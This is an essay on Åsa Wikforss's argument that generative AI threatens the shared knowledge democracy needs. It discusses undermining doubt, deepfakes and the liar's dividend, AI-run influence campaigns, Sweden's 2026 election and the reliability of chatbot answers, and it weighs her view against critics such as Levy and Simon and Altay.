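# Åsa Wikforss on generative AI as a threat to shared knowledge and democracy

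## Why Wikforss thinks democracy depends on shared knowledge

Åsa Wikforss is a Swedish philosopher who argues that democracy depends on knowledge its citizens share, and that generative AI puts this knowledge at risk. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images, sound or video on request. Wikforss began writing and speaking about them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, in articles, interviews, talks and a short book with the neuroscientist Torkel Klingberg. She had already developed the core of her argument in response to lying politicians, science denial and social media.

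Wikforss is professor of theoretical philosophy at Stockholm University, where she works on mind, language and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and she has been a member of the Swedish Academy since 2019. She turned to public questions after 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. She told Murphy-Hollies (2022) that the talk of fake news and alternative facts was "such philosophical nonsense" that she could not just sit and listen. In response she wrote *Alternativa fakta* (2017), a popular book on knowledge and its enemies, and then *Därför demokrati* (2021), on the role of knowledge in a democracy, with her brother Mårten Wikforss. Between the two books she assembled a research programme to study the nature and causes of people's tendency not to accept available knowledge (Wikforss, 2018, *Knowledge Resistance*). The foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond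 awarded the programme SEK 50.4 million in 2018, and some 30 philosophers, psychologists, political scientists and media researchers worked on it until the end of 2024.

Wikforss uses "knowledge resistance" to mean rejecting or denying available knowledge despite clear evidence for it. She explained in IAI's *Why Do We Resist Knowledge?* that it differs from ordinary ignorance because supplying the missing information does not cure it. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread in order to mislead, while misinformation is such information spread without that intent.

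### From voters to their sources

In *Demokratins ödesstund*, Wikforss and Wikforss (2026) argue that voters cannot hold a government to account for its record or give the next one a mandate without some knowledge of society and its history, basic science and how the political system works. They borrow the political scientist Robert Dahl's term "enlightened understanding" for democracy's requirement that everyone have an equal chance to learn about the political alternatives and their likely consequences.

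In a February 2024 interview, Intellect Interviews' *Åsa Wikforss*, Wikforss also objected to populists who treat the will of the people as fixed. She said that what people want depends on the information they receive, so in a society that is not open, one can ask whether they would want the same things if they knew the relevant facts.

That claim is risky on its own, since a government could claim to know what an informed people would want and then ignore what its citizens actually want. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), goes further and uses the need for knowledge to argue against democracy itself. Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024), in *Democracy and Knowledge*, compare Brennan with Wikforss and find that both grant the importance of knowledge but draw very different conclusions from it. Wikforss argues that people have a right to knowledge and that a democratic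 society must make it available to them, without restricting the right to vote. When critics call her emphasis on knowledge elitist, Wikforss and Wikforss reply that it is elitist to think that learning is not for ordinary people. They point out that nineteenth-century democracy developed alongside demands for schools for all, popular education and a free press.

Another kind of sceptic doubts that democracy has much to do with truth. *Därför demokrati* (Wikforss and Wikforss, 2021) discusses the researchers Johan Farkas and Jannick Schou, who criticise the assumption that democracy can be equated with truth and reason. Wikforss's argument doesn't need that assumption, because she separates facts from values. *What is Knowledge Resistance?* (Glüer and Wikforss, 2021) gives the example of a voter who accepts that stricter gun laws reduce deadly violence but opposes them because she cares more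 about the right to carry a gun. She need not be irrational. But a voter who does want less violence has to know which laws would reduce it. Citizens must share this kind of factual knowledge, but they can still want different things.

Voters get some of the knowledge they need through their senses, but most of it comes from the testimony of others, such as a newspaper, a teacher or a climate researcher on the radio. Scientists also rely on testimony outside their own experiments. People learn from testimony only if they trust it, and Glüer and Wikforss describe two ways trust can go wrong. People may distrust a reliable source and miss knowledge they could have had, or trust an unreliable one and end up with false or groundless beliefs. Expert testimony is the most vulnerable to these errors because it is hard for laypeople to check. A layperson who hears that there is an elephant in the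 living room can go and look, but one who hears a result in atmospheric physics can at best check the speaker's credentials.

Experts deserve this trust because well-functioning institutions keep them honest, not simply because they are clever or good. Wikforss told Intellect Interviews that researchers can be as biased, ambitious and greedy as anyone. Their work is checked through peer review, seminars and formal opposition, which is why she calls research "institutionalized doubt". Journalists have professional training and editorial checks. Schools matter too, and she is scornful of the idea that teachers cannot transfer knowledge to pupils, which she says entered the Swedish curriculum in the 1990s. So citizens who know that vaccines are safe rely on a chain of institutions, most of which they have never examined.

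### Undermining doubt

On the traditional account, which Wikforss accepts as far as it goes, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for it. Someone can therefore destroy her knowledge without refuting anything, by attacking her source so that she loses the belief and the grounds for it, even though the claim is still true.

Glüer and Wikforss model rational belief with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They treat testimony as the fact that a given source has made a given claim. To take an invented example, suppose a listener thinks a claim about the climate is as likely to be true as false. She also thinks a climate researcher would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. When the researcher asserts it, her confidence should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If a politician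 then convinces her that researchers would assert it in either case because their grants depend on it, both probabilities become 0.9 and her confidence should return to 0.5, even though the politician has said nothing about the climate.

Undermining doubt destroys knowledge by attacking trust in its source, without showing the claim to be false. Wikforss's standard example is the tobacco industry, which she credits with inventing the method. When research had shown that smoking causes cancer, the companies paid some researchers to pick out data that suited the industry, then relied on journalists who believed that every story has two sides. Historical evidence supports her main point. In 1954, as the Brazilian health institute Fiocruz recounts, a public relations firm working for the major companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of American newspapers, describing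 the research linking smoking to lung cancer as inconclusive. Internal documents that became public decades later show that the companies already accepted the link. An industry memo from 1969 contains the line "Doubt is our product".

Journalists contributed to this by creating what Wikforss calls false balance, the impression of two equally reasonable camps when nearly all the evidence is on one side. She told Intellect Interviews that people who have this impression are reasonable to conclude that the experts have not settled the question. Newspaper readers who encounter one scientist from each camp do not see the hundreds of studies behind one of them, so they reason well from a bad sample. Misleading the public does not require bad science. The philosopher Levy (2022) notes in *Bad Beliefs* that much of the research the tobacco companies funded was legitimate work on real but rare causes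 of cancer, such as indoor pollution, which drew attention away from cigarettes. He also cites modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which policy makers become increasingly convinced of a falsehood while scientists converge on the truth, even though the propagandists promote only genuine, well-conducted studies that happen to mislead.

Wikforss says that one should always doubt, but on solid grounds. Institutions do sometimes give people such grounds. She mentions the scandal at the Karolinska Institute around the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, which journalists helped to expose, and Levy adds the pharmaceutical companies that worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce advertising disguised as peer-reviewed journals. Citizens who trust medical research a little less after hearing of such cases have good reason to, and their doubt is not the result of a campaign to mislead them.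 Her argument therefore needs institutions that earn trust as well as citizens who give it, which is presumably why she insists so much on keeping institutions in working order.

### People have stayed the same

Although knowledge has always depended on trust, Wikforss sees a new danger to democracy in the changed information and political environment. "What has changed recently isn't so much the psychology but the environment," she told Murphy-Hollies. In Universitetsläraren's *Democracy in danger when knowledge is undermined*, she says politicians and journalists have underestimated how radically the information landscape differs from that of 20 years ago. Digital platforms gave anyone who wants to manipulate voters new tools, from targeted messages to troll factories.

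In their 2026 book, Wikforss and Wikforss use timing to connect democracy's decline with social media and smartphones. They write that democracy was strongest worldwide around 2010 and began to decline just after social media broke through (2004–2009) and smartphones became common (around 2008). They warn that this timing does not prove cause. The timing also matches less closely than they suggest, since a few pages earlier they date the global retreat of democracy from the early 2000s, before most people had social media or smartphones.

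The research programme provides better support. The media researchers collected more than a million texts published between 2018 and 2023 by 36 Swedish news and alternative media outlets, and the programme also ran a four-wave panel survey. In the final report, Wikforss concludes that the supply of information has grown dramatically, that established news media have lost much of their role as gatekeepers, and that people now find it far easier to pick sources that agree with them. People who deliberately avoid the news hold more misperceptions than others. Such findings are mostly correlations, and may arise partly because people who already hold odd beliefs seek out odd media. Universitetsläraren reports that Swedes' overall trust in traditional media and public institutions has barely changed in ten years, but trust differs widely between parties. In 2024, only 31 per cent of Sweden Democrat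 sympathisers trusted the public broadcaster Swedish Radio, compared with 57 per cent of Moderate sympathisers, 61 per cent of Christian Democrat sympathisers and 81 to 92 per cent of those of the other parties. This split may be as bad for shared knowledge as a general collapse in trust, since voters who trust different sources will end up with different beliefs about the facts.

### Are bad beliefs irrational?

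If the environment has changed and people have not, there may be nothing wrong with the people, which is roughly what Neil Levy concludes. He calls a belief "bad" if it conflicts with the view of the relevant experts and someone holds it although the evidence, or at least the fact that the experts think otherwise, is widely available. Denying climate change is a typical case. Most explanations appeal to bias or wishful thinking, but Levy argues that in central cases such beliefs come from "genuinely and wholly rational processes" working on misleading input. Similarly, a tourist who gets lost because pranksters altered the map at the tourist office has not reasoned badly.

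The argument depends on higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people respond to it. Nobody can check climate science alone, so everyone, including climate sceptics, defers to sources that seem competent and well-meaning. Sceptics defer to the wrong sources and cannot easily tell, because the signs of expertise are unreliable in what Levy calls a polluted epistemic environment. For example, climate denialists set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change" whose reports copied the format of the real panel's, section by section. *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (Levy, 2025) restates the argument, attributing the mistake to false background beliefs about who is reliable and holding that people are not to blame for these beliefs.

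Wikforss (2025), in *Bad Beliefs and Knowledge Resistance*, a seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, rejected this defence and maintained that bad beliefs tend to be irrational in the central cases. She had earlier given Murphy-Hollies a reason for thinking so. Someone who has read nothing but conspiracy sites may respond sensibly to a climate scientist, given what they already believe, but the irrationality usually lies "upstream", in the trust that led them to those sites. Only a person in something like a closed sect could arrive at wild beliefs without being irrational at some point, and such conditions are rare. Even in places where everyone watches Fox News, people know that the *New York Times* exists and, she thinks, have no good reason to distrust it.

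I doubt Levy would accept the last step, because on his account years of attacks on the newspaper are higher-order evidence that gives people who don't read it a reason.

Wikforss's own tobacco example supports the same point. If newspaper readers in the 1950s were rational to think that the experts disagreed, then they held a bad belief in Levy's sense but were not resisting knowledge in Wikforss's sense. How many of today's climate sceptics resemble those readers is an empirical question.

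It is also hard to test, as Wikforss concedes. A belief that comes from knowledge resistance can look just like one that is rational given what the person already believed. This problem affects the best-known experiments in the field, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues. In one common design, researchers show participants versions of a study that differ only in their conclusion, so that each version suits the politics of some participants and offends others. If participants' ratings depend on whether the conclusion suits their politics, the researchers infer that political loyalty distorted their reasoning. But people's politics correlate with their earlier beliefs, and anyone has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts what they took to be well established. Wikforss reported preliminary data from her programme suggesting that this confound is "very real", and in the final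 report she writes that there is "more rationality in the phenomena than assumed", which brings her much of the way towards Levy's view.

Levy and Wikforss both want to repair the environment, but they still disagree about whether to help the believer too. Levy expects only very marginal gains from training people's judgement, because he thinks they mostly judge well already. Wikforss wants to do both, and her programme has some evidence that helping the believer works. In its experiments, biased readings of research findings shrank or vanished when the researchers made the findings easier to interpret. *Bad beliefs*, an article that shares its title with Levy's book, takes a position between theirs, holding that many of the processes behind such beliefs are neither rational nor irrational but automatic in a way that bypasses reasons.

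### Group loyalty

Mikael Klintman, a sociologist at Lund University, emphasizes social motives instead in *Knowledge resistance* (Klintman, 2019). He told Universitetsläraren that people can reason well about facts, but that since the days of hunter-gatherers it has mattered more to them to be trusted and valued in their group, so they side with the group when it conflicts with the facts. Wikforss once emphasized this motive too, and called identity protection a common cause of knowledge resistance in the interview with IAI. But she has always objected to calling such resistance rational without qualification. Keeping a false belief may help a person's standing among friends, which makes it practically rational, but it is still a poor response to evidence.

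Her programme's results have since made her more doubtful that group identity is the main cause. They do not rule it out, because the psychologists also found that biased interpretation disappeared when they reduced social threat, as Klintman would predict. But the Swedish trust figures are hard to explain by political camp alone. The group with 81 to 92 per cent trust in Swedish Radio includes sympathisers of the Liberals, who joined the Moderates and Christian Democrats in government after the 2022 election.

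Based on his diagnosis, Klintman would reduce segregation between groups and present climate policy to conservatives in terms of leadership and loyalty instead of fairness. He also favours pilot projects, because opponents often come to accept a measure once it is running, as they did with congestion charges.

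## AI-made disinformation, fake evidence and elections

Wikforss extended her account of the changed information environment to AI on a panel organised by the law firm Roschier, with the anthropologist Katarina Grafman and the philosopher Pii Telakivi. According to Roschier's *What remains human in the age of AI?* (2026), she said that "we now have the task of finding reliable sources ourselves", which institutions used to do. AI makes this harder by producing convincing fake images, videos, news and even scientific claims. She saw a risk that misplaced confidence leaves people open to downward spirals of disinformation, though she didn't think they were becoming less intelligent.

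Roschier paraphrases this last point, so it is unclear whether people are confident in the fakes or in their own ability to spot them. The second reading fits better with what Wikforss had just said, since people who have taken over a job from editors and teachers may not notice how hard it is. A spiral could then start with a single mistake, because someone who trusts a bad source will use it to judge the next one.

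Wikforss has said little about AI and elections. Roschier reports nothing from her on the subject. In her 2024 interview with Intellect Interviews, she discussed troll factories and the belief that Joe Biden stole the 2020 American election, but did not mention AI. When she told Universitetsläraren that disinformation was manipulating voters, she was describing the digital platforms of 2016. Her general argument applies to AI-made election material, but the details below come mostly from other people.

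### Believing fakes and doubting real evidence

Fakes can damage what voters know in two ways. A voter may believe a fake and form a false belief. Or she may stop believing genuine recordings because she thinks they could be faked, and so lose knowledge she would otherwise have had. This second harm can happen even if nobody has made a fake.

Jutta Haider, a professor of library and information science at the University of Borås, told Universitetsläraren that realistic fakes already undermine accountability, because people can more easily dismiss inconvenient material as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". It resembles the undermining doubt that Wikforss describes in the tobacco industry, except that the liar attacks a whole type of evidence instead of a particular group of experts.

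Bayes' theorem shows how large the loss could be, as in this example, which is not Wikforss's own. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a minister took a bribe, and then sees a video of the minister taking it. She thinks such a video would turn up with probability 0.9 if the minister took the bribe and 0.01 if not, because few people could fake it. The video favours guilt by 90 to 1, so her confidence should rise to about 99 per cent. If fakes become easy to make and she raises the 0.01 to 0.3, the same video favours guilt by only 3 to 1, and her confidence should rise only to 75 per cent.

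The effect is larger for people who doubted the accusation to begin with. A supporter of the minister who starts at 20 per cent would have reached 96 per cent under the old conditions, but now reaches only 43 per cent. The old video would have convinced both voters, but they end up on opposite sides after seeing the new one.

The 0.3 stands for how often a fake like this turns up when nothing has happened, not how easily someone could make one. If such fakes really are that common, the voter is right to be less sure, and the technology has left her knowing less. If they are rare and she has picked up the number from alarming news reports, she is wrongly discounting good evidence. Institutions can also lower the number, though this only helps voters who trust them. If a broadcaster shows every genuine video it receives but catches 29 out of 30 fakes, the 0.3 falls to 0.01 for videos she sees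 on its news programme, and she can be 99 per cent confident again.

People have already dismissed real evidence in this way. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a claim spread online that photos of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. As the Atlantic Council (2024) recounts, the plane stood at an angle to the crowd, thousands of people were there, and journalists had taken their own photos. Anyone could therefore check the claim quickly, but it would be much harder to show that a secret recording of two people in a room was real.

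The liar's dividend is older than generative AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT. They argue that such denials work mainly because of partisanship and existing trust in the speaker, and less because of the technology. The example above partly supports them, since the minister's supporter and the undecided voter end up far apart after the same video. But both also lose confidence compared with the old conditions, and that part of the loss comes from the technology.

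Some evidence suggests that people are more prone to excessive doubt than to gullibility. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI and elections are overblown. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are on average good at telling false news from true but tend to be too sceptical of true news. The studies concern news in general, so they do not settle how people respond to a realistic AI video. Still, they suggest that Wikforss should worry at least as much about misplaced distrust as about misplaced trust.

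### Troll factories

A troll factory runs many fake or anonymous accounts to push political messages. Wikforss told Intellect Interviews that its techniques are the opposite of what characterises an open society. Nobody can tell who the sender is, so people cannot practise source criticism, which means judging a claim by who makes it, on what evidence and with what interest. The number of accounts makes one sender look like many, creating a false "popular will". She added that troll factories stir up mobs against journalists, researchers and politicians from other parties.

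Faking the number of people who support a claim works because independent agreement is normally strong evidence. Suppose ten strangers each write that a polling station turned voters away, and each post is twice as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. Together, the posts favour the story by 1,024 to 1 if they are independent, but by only 2 to 1 if one person wrote them all. A reader who cannot see who is behind the accounts cannot know which figure to use.

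The channel TV4 revealed in 2024 that the Sweden Democrats, a party in the Swedish parliament, had their own troll factory. Ola Svenonius, a research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, told Universitetsläraren that political actors had done such things before, but perhaps never so obviously in Sweden.

Generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce and harder to detect. The Munich Security Conference notes that older bot networks could often be recognised by their automated behaviour, whereas AI-run accounts are less conspicuous. Operators can also use AI to fill an authentic-looking news site with harmless articles, then place a few deceptive ones among them. Before the Swedish election of 2026, *Så kan valet 2026 påverkas av AI-bluffarna* (Lundberg and Christiansen, 2026) presented two AI personas, Thindra and Signe, who look like ordinary young women. Small clues revealed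 that they were AI-made: every clip lasted less than 12 seconds, their hair looked like something from a Disney film, and there were some strange cats. Better video models will presumably remove such clues.

By 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could run a whole influence campaign. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built such agents on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. American officials and security researchers described the campaigns to the newspaper, which called them crude.

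Other operators fake expertise. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had blocked the accounts behind a pro-Russian operation that used ChatGPT. Ginzburg (2026) reports in *OpenAI חשפה*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, that the operation centred on an invented research institute that posed as Israeli, published stolen articles, and claimed links to Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The operation is close to Wikforss's worry about fake scientific claims because it forged the credentials that laypeople rely on.

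None of this shows that many people believed the posts, or even saw them.

### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier made that objection in 2023, when most of the alarm was still about the future. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. Misinformation was already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, active group with strong partisan views or low trust in institutions sought it out and consumed most of it. Making more would therefore change little unless these people couldn't already find enough, and Simon and colleagues saw no sign of that.

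Simon and colleagues gave a similar answer to the worry that AI would improve the quality of misleading content. Propagandists had long been able to use Photoshop but often didn't, because an old photo with a false caption worked just as well. Most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI could also help those outlets. Because reliable content was so much more common, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misleading content. They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with strong media.

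The 2024 elections went much as they had expected. Government Technology reports that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked at more than 100 national elections since 2023 and identified AI interference in only 19. They found no clear signs that it had significantly changed the results from what polls had predicted. Simon and Altay concluded that AI had mattered far less than familiar factors such as politicians' willingness to lie.

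Their explanation is that voters are hard to persuade with any tool. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. AI does not obviously make persuasion easier. *Don't Panic (Yet)* describes an experiment in which messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but tailoring them to the individual made them no more effective. American campaign teams in 2024 mostly used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails.

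This is good evidence against the idea that AI fakes swing elections. It is weaker evidence against Wikforss, whose argument is about what citizens know. Voters can become misinformed without switching parties. She told Intellect Interviews that 70 to 75 per cent of Trump voters say the 2020 election was stolen, though she warned that some may only be expressing support for Trump or general dissatisfaction. Even if only half of them mean it, that is a serious failure of shared knowledge, and it may not have changed any votes. It also happened without generative AI, which suggests that a politician with a large following can do this kind of damage with very simple means.

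In one experiment in the review, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on their political knowledge or on how legitimate they thought the election was. But removing ads for six weeks is a poor test of how years of hostile messages affect trust.

Wikforss could also question whether demand for misinformation is as independent of supply as Simon and colleagues assume. They say people with low trust in institutions look for misinformation, while she says disinformation is one cause of that low trust. If so, what people see today affects what they look for later. Her colleague Jesper Strömbäck has some evidence for this view. He studied tweets by Swedish members of parliament in 2020–2021 and found that Moderates and Sweden Democrats wrote 89 per cent of those that criticised traditional media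 in an undermining way. He told Universitetsläraren that sympathisers pick up on such attacks and turn to sources that share their opinions. His study did not measure how the tweets affected readers.

The 2024 results may also be going out of date. Agents that open accounts and spread their own posts make disinformation easier to distribute as well as produce, though they still have to attract an audience. Established political organisations have also become bolder. During the 2026 midterm campaign, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which can reach viewers without a troll factory, released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The deepfake, an AI-made video that passes for a genuine one, showed him reading his old social media posts aloud, which he had never done on camera. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*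 (2026) reports that the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner.

### Sweden's election in 2026

Before Sweden voted on 13 September 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought that foreign attempts to influence the country that year were very or quite likely, according to a Swedish Psychological Defence Agency poll cited in Euronews' *How Sweden is fighting AI bots and Russian influence at the polls* (2026). The agency had also found a network of about 1,200 fake accounts on X, some of them run by AI. According to Izvestia Ukraine's summary of the Euronews report, *Швеція готується протистояти спробам втручання штучного інтелекту у вибори* (2026), the accounts produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and reposts in 2025 and 2026, a little over 40 per account, before X removed them. The agency did not consider Sweden a priority target for Russian influence.

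The day after the vote, the agency and Sweden's National Cyber Security Centre announced that they had seen no major cyberattacks or coordinated foreign influence. According to Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (2026), the agency's operational head, Karin Lönnheden, said it had seen no extensive coordinated activity "from actors that we follow". This is reassuring about foreign states, but it does not cover Swedish actors or what happened after the announcement.

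Claims of election fraud had begun before election day, and they started from a real technical error. On 4 September the Swedish Election Authority reported the error, which it feared might affect about 4,000 advance votes. Someone wrote "Voter fraud everywhere" on X (Nilsson, *Rumours Of Voter Fraud Spread After Voting Problems In Sweden*, 2026). The authority rejected the claim, but the rumours grew and spread abroad. By early October the Swedish Institute, a government agency that monitors how other countries see Sweden, had counted some 100,000 posts. Its director-general, Madeleine Sjöstedt, said that big accounts critical of migration, with millions of followers, were driving the traffic (Sweden Herald, *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts*, 2026).

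This looks more like what Simon and Altay describe than like an AI-run troll factory. Popular accounts gave an audience a story it was ready to believe, and Sjöstedt did not attribute any of it to AI. Some of the suspicion may have been justified, since the authorities were investigating possible fraud in Järva, Landskrona and Luleå, among other places. Calling all of it disinformation would be unfair to people who were asking reasonable questions about those cases.

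Gustafsson (2026) reports in *Experten* that AI made the senders harder to identify. Wikforss makes the same complaint about troll factories. The researcher Andreas Önnerfors warned against mistaking social media debate for genuine political opinion, which is close to Wikforss's point about a false popular will.

### Slow damage

The security expert Hanna Linderstål was more worried about the long term than about this election. She told Swedish Radio that messages about fraud could amount to "cognitive warfare", meaning manipulating what people think about the political system as a whole. Turnout could eventually fall if more people feel that voting makes no difference. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, also argue for shifting attention from single elections to longer-term risks. They name the replacement of political communication by AI, the concentration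 of wealth and power, and economic trends that further weaken already struggling sources of trustworthy information. The last is closest to Wikforss's own concern, because without such sources voters have nobody to check a video for them.

A prediction of slow damage is hard to test, because no number of uneventful elections can disprove a claim about the distant future. The prediction would be more convincing with evidence that trust in genuine recordings or in election results is falling where people encounter more AI fakes. Universitetsläraren noted that researchers had not yet been able to establish even that AI had drastically increased the amount of disinformation. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 show that AI can now do this.

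Warnings about AI may cause some of the damage. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, argue that voters who keep hearing that AI manipulates elections may doubt a result even when AI played no part in it, especially after a close race. In an American study they cite, four out of five respondents worried about AI's role in election misinformation in 2024, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. This correlation may arise because worried people read more about AI. But the bribery example shows how the harm could arise, since a voter who overestimates the number of fakes will doubt real videos just as she would if the fakes existed.

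Wikforss therefore has to warn people about fakes without teaching them to distrust everything. Simon and Altay do not recommend silence either, and they concede that underreacting to AI may do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

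## Chatbots as sources, and why people should still learn

Chatbots can also affect what citizens know without any fakes or troll factories, because people now ask them questions directly. A student who can ask a chatbot anything may wonder why she should learn things herself. Wikforss discussed this question with Torkel Klingberg, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Karolinska Institutet, in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter on 11 October 2024. In *The Meaning of Knowledge*, Klingberg and Wikforss (2024) warn that AI may make young people less interested in acquiring knowledge and, in the worst case, lead to "a human resignation to technology".

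Their evidence comes from the Youth Barometer, a Swedish survey of young people in which 62 per cent said AI would make it harder to enter the labour market and 30 per cent said it had made them think about their choice of education. One respondent asked why anyone should study for several years if a computer will take the job anyway. These answers show worry about work more than a loss of interest in knowledge. Those who thought about their choice of education may have chosen a longer or harder course, or changed nothing.

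### Six reasons to learn

Klingberg and Wikforss offer six arguments for convincing a discouraged teenager to learn. Knowledge makes further learning easier, because people learn new facts by connecting them to what they already know, and future jobs will probably require people to keep learning. Education raises intelligence. Critical thinking requires knowledge, and so do freedom and democratic influence. People who want to improve society need knowledge to deal with problems such as climate change and pandemics, and to make sure that AI develops in ways that benefit people. Finally, education gives people a richer life.

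Klingberg and Wikforss say that each year of school or university raises IQ by about 1.5 points, which is a cautious estimate. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018), a meta-analysis of 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants, estimated a gain of roughly 1 to 5 points a year. Studies that controlled for people's earlier test scores gave about 1.2 points, reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling about 2.1, and comparisons of children on either side of a school-entry cut-off about 5.2. But all these people went to school before chatbots existed, so the results don't show how much a pupil gains from a year of school while letting AI do much of the work.

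The last argument marks a change in emphasis. In *Om de eviga frågorna om vad skolan bör ägna sig åt*, a review of *Alternativa fakta*, Roth (2019) quotes Wikforss as writing that knowledge has no value in itself, and takes her to mean that it is only a means to something higher. The 2024 article says that education is part of realising one's potential, which is a stronger position against AI. If knowledge is only a means, a chatbot that reaches the same end makes it unnecessary, but a chatbot cannot realise a person's potential for her.

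Klingberg and Wikforss made the same case at greater length in *Varför lära?*, published in Sweden by Natur & Kultur. According to Grand Agency, which handles the rights, the book gives six reasons to keep learning in 92 pages, and rights have been sold in ten other countries. Penguin lists the English edition, *Why Learn?*, for release on 23 February 2027. Penguin Random House adds in its promotional blurb that people learn through struggle and that each email they leave to AI makes them worse at communicating, but the article does not make the claim about emails.

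### Judging an answer

The two arguments that matter most for democracy concern critical thinking and manipulation. Klingberg and Wikforss hold that critical thinking is domain-specific, meaning that people's ability to assess claims about a subject depends on their knowledge of it. A historian may quickly spot a serious error in an account of the French Revolution but miss an equally bad one in a vaccine trial. Klingberg and Wikforss expect AI-made disinformation to test this ability more and more.

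Some evidence fits this view. Quillette's *Thinking Critically about Critical Thinking* (2021) cites an analysis in which college improved students' critical thinking whether or not they had taken a course in it. Subject knowledge may explain the improvement, though students in most subjects also practise arguing and weighing evidence.

A trial in Uganda counts against a strict version of the view. As Berentson-Shaw recounts in an extract from *Talking Truth in a Post-Truth World*, the researchers aimed to teach children general critical thinking skills. Nsangi and colleagues reported in the Lancet in 2017 that 69 per cent of the children who had the lessons passed a test on judging claims about medical treatments, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The children had learned to ask, for instance, whether anyone had compared a treatment with something else, which is useful even for illnesses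 they know nothing about. That question might not help them much with a claim about tax policy, so the trial shows that some skills carry over within a broad field such as health, but not how well they carry over to other fields.

It follows fairly directly from what Klingberg and Wikforss say about critical thinking, combined with Wikforss's older point that laypeople cannot check expert testimony, that a person who lacks knowledge cannot tell a good chatbot answer from a fluent bad one. They do not say this themselves, but others have made parts of the argument explicitly. Zuber and Gogoll (2023), in *Vox Populi, Vox ChatGPT*, write that chatbot output presents "a pretense of wisdom" because it imitates well-considered opinion. The psychologist Daniel Willingham said in an interview republished by the Chinese site Huxiu in June 2026 that the more people know about a field, the better they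 recognise AI's wrong answers.

How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the assistants compete with them for an audience. They also tested models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

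A calculation with the 20 per cent figure shows how much knowledge helps in judging an answer. Suppose two people read an answer and find nothing wrong with it. One knows the subject and would notice three out of four bad answers, while the other would notice one in ten, and neither ever rejects a good one. The first can be 94 per cent confident that the answer is good and the second 82 per cent, barely more than the 80 per cent that was justified before reading it.

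If only 2 per cent of answers are bad, however, the figures become 99.5 and 98 per cent. The better chatbots get, the less a reader gains from being able to check them, at least for ordinary factual questions. An argument for learning that rests on chatbots' mistakes will therefore weaken with time, but the other arguments do not depend on them.

Both readers in the example also know how good they are at spotting errors, and real people may not. The teacher's guide to Wikforss's 2017 book *Alternativa fakta* (Sahlin, 2020) cites a study published by the University of Gothenburg in which the pupils who claimed to be good at source criticism online did worst at it. In the podcast episode *Bildning i en tid av AI* (Angner, 2026), Erik Angner, professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University, discusses why AI risks making people more self-confident instead of smarter. Wikforss warned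 of similar misplaced confidence on the Roschier panel, although she was talking about finding reliable sources among fakes.

### Trusting what one cannot check

People already rely on experts they cannot check, and this mostly works well. A patient does not need to study medicine before taking her doctor's advice. The student magazine Spiegeloog argues that nobody can think critically in every field of science, so it is sensible to accept the conclusions of people who can do so in a given field. If so, why would it be dangerous to accept an answer from a chatbot that is usually correct?

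Wikforss can hardly object to all deference, since her own account of knowledge depends on it. *Alternativa fakta* recommends source trust (*källtillit*) alongside source criticism. *Källtillit i skolans undervisning* (Sundin and Haider, 2019), a text for the Swedish National Agency for Education, also teaches source trust.

Her best reply is that medical schools, licensing authorities and colleagues check the doctor, and can find mistakes that the patient would miss. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) builds on this idea a theory of knowledge in which the justification for a belief is spread across groups of people. A chatbot answer may draw on the work of such groups, but a user who cannot see where a claim came from does not know whether any of them has checked it. The broadcasters' figure of 31 per cent for faulty sourcing is therefore as worrying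 for Wikforss as their figure for inaccuracy.

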